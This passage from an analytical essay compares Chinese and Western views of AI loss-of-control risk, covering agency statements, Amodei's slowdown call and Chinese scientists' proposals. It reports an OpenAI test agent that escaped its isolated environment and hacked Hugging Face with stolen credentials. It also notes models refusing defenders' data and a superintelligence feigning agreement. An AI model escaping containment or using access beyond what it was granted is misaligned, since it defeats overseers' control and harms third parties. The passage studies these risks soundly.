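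American security agencies also worry about who holds AI technology, so it would be unfair to call the Chinese agencies' thinking peculiarly Chinese. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that, in the same week as Chen's article, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models. Chen is best compared with the head of an American security agency, and Carlsmith probably with Weng.

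Some Western work applies the idea of loss of control to a security agency's own tools. Barrett and colleagues use an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents as their test case, and examine how its officers could lose control without any component breaking down. Their method comes from industries such as aviation, where engineers treat an accident as a failure of control. Chen, by contrast, warns about AI that others use against China, and none of his six risks is a failure of his ministry's own systems.

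The entries on likelihood are hard to compare. TC260's phrase is not a probability, and Weng tells designers to assume the worst instead of giving one. A planner who accepts Carlsmith's lower figure might still want strong precautions, because a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss is very large by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. But the planner could weigh the drawbacks of each precaution against that probability, which Weng's rule does not allow.

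### The July 2026 attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had left its isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 星岛头条's *AI失控︱OpenAI旗下AI代理自行入侵初创公司 专家：网络安全响警钟* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, explains that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased OpenAI model. The test measured whether they could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for it. The agent inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity.

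For people who accept the Western argument, this is good evidence for its third step. OpenAI said the agent had gone to extremes to achieve a narrow test goal, including using stolen login details. The goal gave it a reason to seek access that nobody had granted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, compared AI models to an octopus that can squeeze through any gap. *OpenAI承認AI模型「叛變」！代理入侵Hugging Face、突破隔離環境發動駭客攻擊*, a Taiwanese account by 莊, reports that she told Reuters that laboratories and government evaluators could not yet contain such an escape and warn its victims. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for compulsory independent testing and more international cooperation.

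Sceptics can also cite the same incident. OpenAI had asked the agent to hack, with its safeguards turned down, and people regained control, so it was not a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. In Apollo Research's terms it was probably a deviation. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that similar intrusions were possible with widely available technology, and that his company's own agents had achieved comparable results with older models. If he is right, criminals using ordinary models are at least as urgent a problem as agents escaping from laboratories, a position closer to the Chinese security ministry's view.

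Wang Lihong of the CAC cited such incidents in September as evidence that extreme loss of control was becoming apparent. Chinese-language journalists had already used stronger words. The Taiwanese headline has 叛變 ("mutiny") in quotation marks, though the article itself describes an agent that accidentally got out of control (意外失控). A week after the disclosure, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a video, *OpenAI智能体侵入Hugging Face，AI真的会“造反”吗？* (2026), asking experts whether AI would one day gain autonomous consciousness and "rebel" (造反). Both words suggest that the agent had turned against a master, but the known facts fit better with an agent that pursued its assigned test too far.

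星岛头条 uses both 失控 and 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control"). TC260 put the second phrase in its heading about self-aware AI, but 星岛头条 applies it to an agent that nobody claims was conscious. Journalists, at least, can evidently write about an AI escaping human control without assuming that it first became self-aware.

The attack also gave China's AI industry an example to cite. Leading American models refused to process the data Hugging Face needed for its investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers. This is a strong argument for open models as a defence, but the danger Suiche described remains, because an attacker can download the same kind of model and nobody can recall it.

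### Chinese replies to a call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also warned of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China took the lead in AI, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

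The replies came quickly, and most were about the chips. On 13 September an editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that hid provisions for containing China under talk of global safety. According to Mint, it also called Amodei's hope of containing China's AI an "unrealistic delusion". The next day foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

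Mint reports what seems to be the same answer with "threat narratives" in place of "fearmongering". "Fearmongering" can suggest that Guo thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated, and Mint opens its article with that claim. "Threat narratives" suggests that he objected to descriptions of China as a threat. That fits the question, since Mint says a journalist had asked whether China's AI industry endangered the United States. His call the next day for stronger safeguards against AI getting out of control also supports the second reading.

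These replies dispute Amodei's motives and his remedy, but none disputes that agents might escape. They have a point about the remedy, because if the danger is an AI that nobody can control, it matters less which country builds it. Amodei fears a Chinese lead because of who would hold the technology, and Chen fears American models for the same reason.

Amodei's two demands can be compatible, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down without falling behind. But he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, and under his plan China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in return for safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like when Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

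The American government also rejected the slowdown. The Korea Times reported that President Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Both governments object because each expects the other to benefit from any pause.

### Chinese scientists who share the concern

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed warnings with Western proponents of the catastrophic-risk argument. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and Russell. The group has since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions and under human control, the central concern of the Western argument.

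The London meeting, at the Royal Society in April 2026, was mostly about misuse. The scientists expected that groups with very limited resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They asked governments to agree on levels of hacking ability at which developers would be legally required to test a model and delay its release. They also wanted developers to keep data on dangerous pathogens out of the training of open models, as TC260 also proposes. Loss of control over "increasingly autonomous AI systems" appears once, near the end, among the later risks for which the problems with hacking should serve as a warning.

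The London statement's emphasis on misuse does not mean that the scientists had changed their minds. Misuse was the more immediate danger, and governments that distrust each other can agree about terrorists more easily than about limits on their own laboratories. But taken alone, the statement has priorities close to those of the Tsinghua report on misuse, and it gives loss of control even less prominence than Framework 2.0 does.

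The Chinese and English texts of the statement, both on the website of 清华大学智能产业研究院, also give different figures for what is at stake. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). The difference is probably a translator's mistake with the Chinese units of ten thousand and a hundred million.

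Other Chinese scientists share the concern but disagree about the response. Huang Tiejun, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with six others, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by 2025 he was arguing that people should make stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is sharp. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research, so his call for better shields has had little effect there.

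Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. His laboratory has done much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo, who sees a harder problem, has said that people who want intelligent machines cannot also make them obey completely, and must give them some freedom. His view is a more direct challenge than anything in the security journals to the official demand that AI always remain under human control.

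The Fudan report of July 2026 comes from an institute for the ethics of technology, though computer scientists advised on it. For AI with human-level general intelligence, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues name mismatched goals (目标不一致) and growing autonomy as risks, which supplies the cause that TC260 leaves out. For superintelligence, they ask whether humans can keep overall control at all. They also reject the view of AI as a tool, because that view leads people to overlook dangers that ordinary tools do not have.

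A framework by Concordia AI lists misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks separately. This avoids an ambiguity in much of the official Chinese writing, where 失控 ("loss of control") can mean an accident or an escape. Yang and colleagues, however, think such lists will fail for superintelligence, because its risks have no clear limits and arise from how people and machines live together.

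They call the new kind of danger 存在论风险, literally "ontological risk", by which they mean a change in how people exist, think and relate to one another. A translator could easily render the term as "existential risk", which in English means the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of its future. Their main case is the suicide of an American man who had grown emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot. His father is suing the company over the death. A chatbot can cause this kind of harm even when its operator can still switch it off.

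Their remedy is a contract between people and AI. An AI that met a conflict of values it could not resolve would stop and refer it to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. In a later and more speculative chapter, people who had refused all technical enhancement would have the same voting weight as a superintelligence on changes to the contract. The argument is that an unequal contract would be a command, and people could not enforce a command against something stronger than themselves.

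The contract has the same weakness. If people cannot enforce a command against a superintelligence, they cannot enforce a contract either, and an AI of the kind Bostrom describes would agree to whatever helped it for as long as it needed to. The proposal can work only if the AI already wants to keep its promises, so someone would first have to work out how to give it the right goals.
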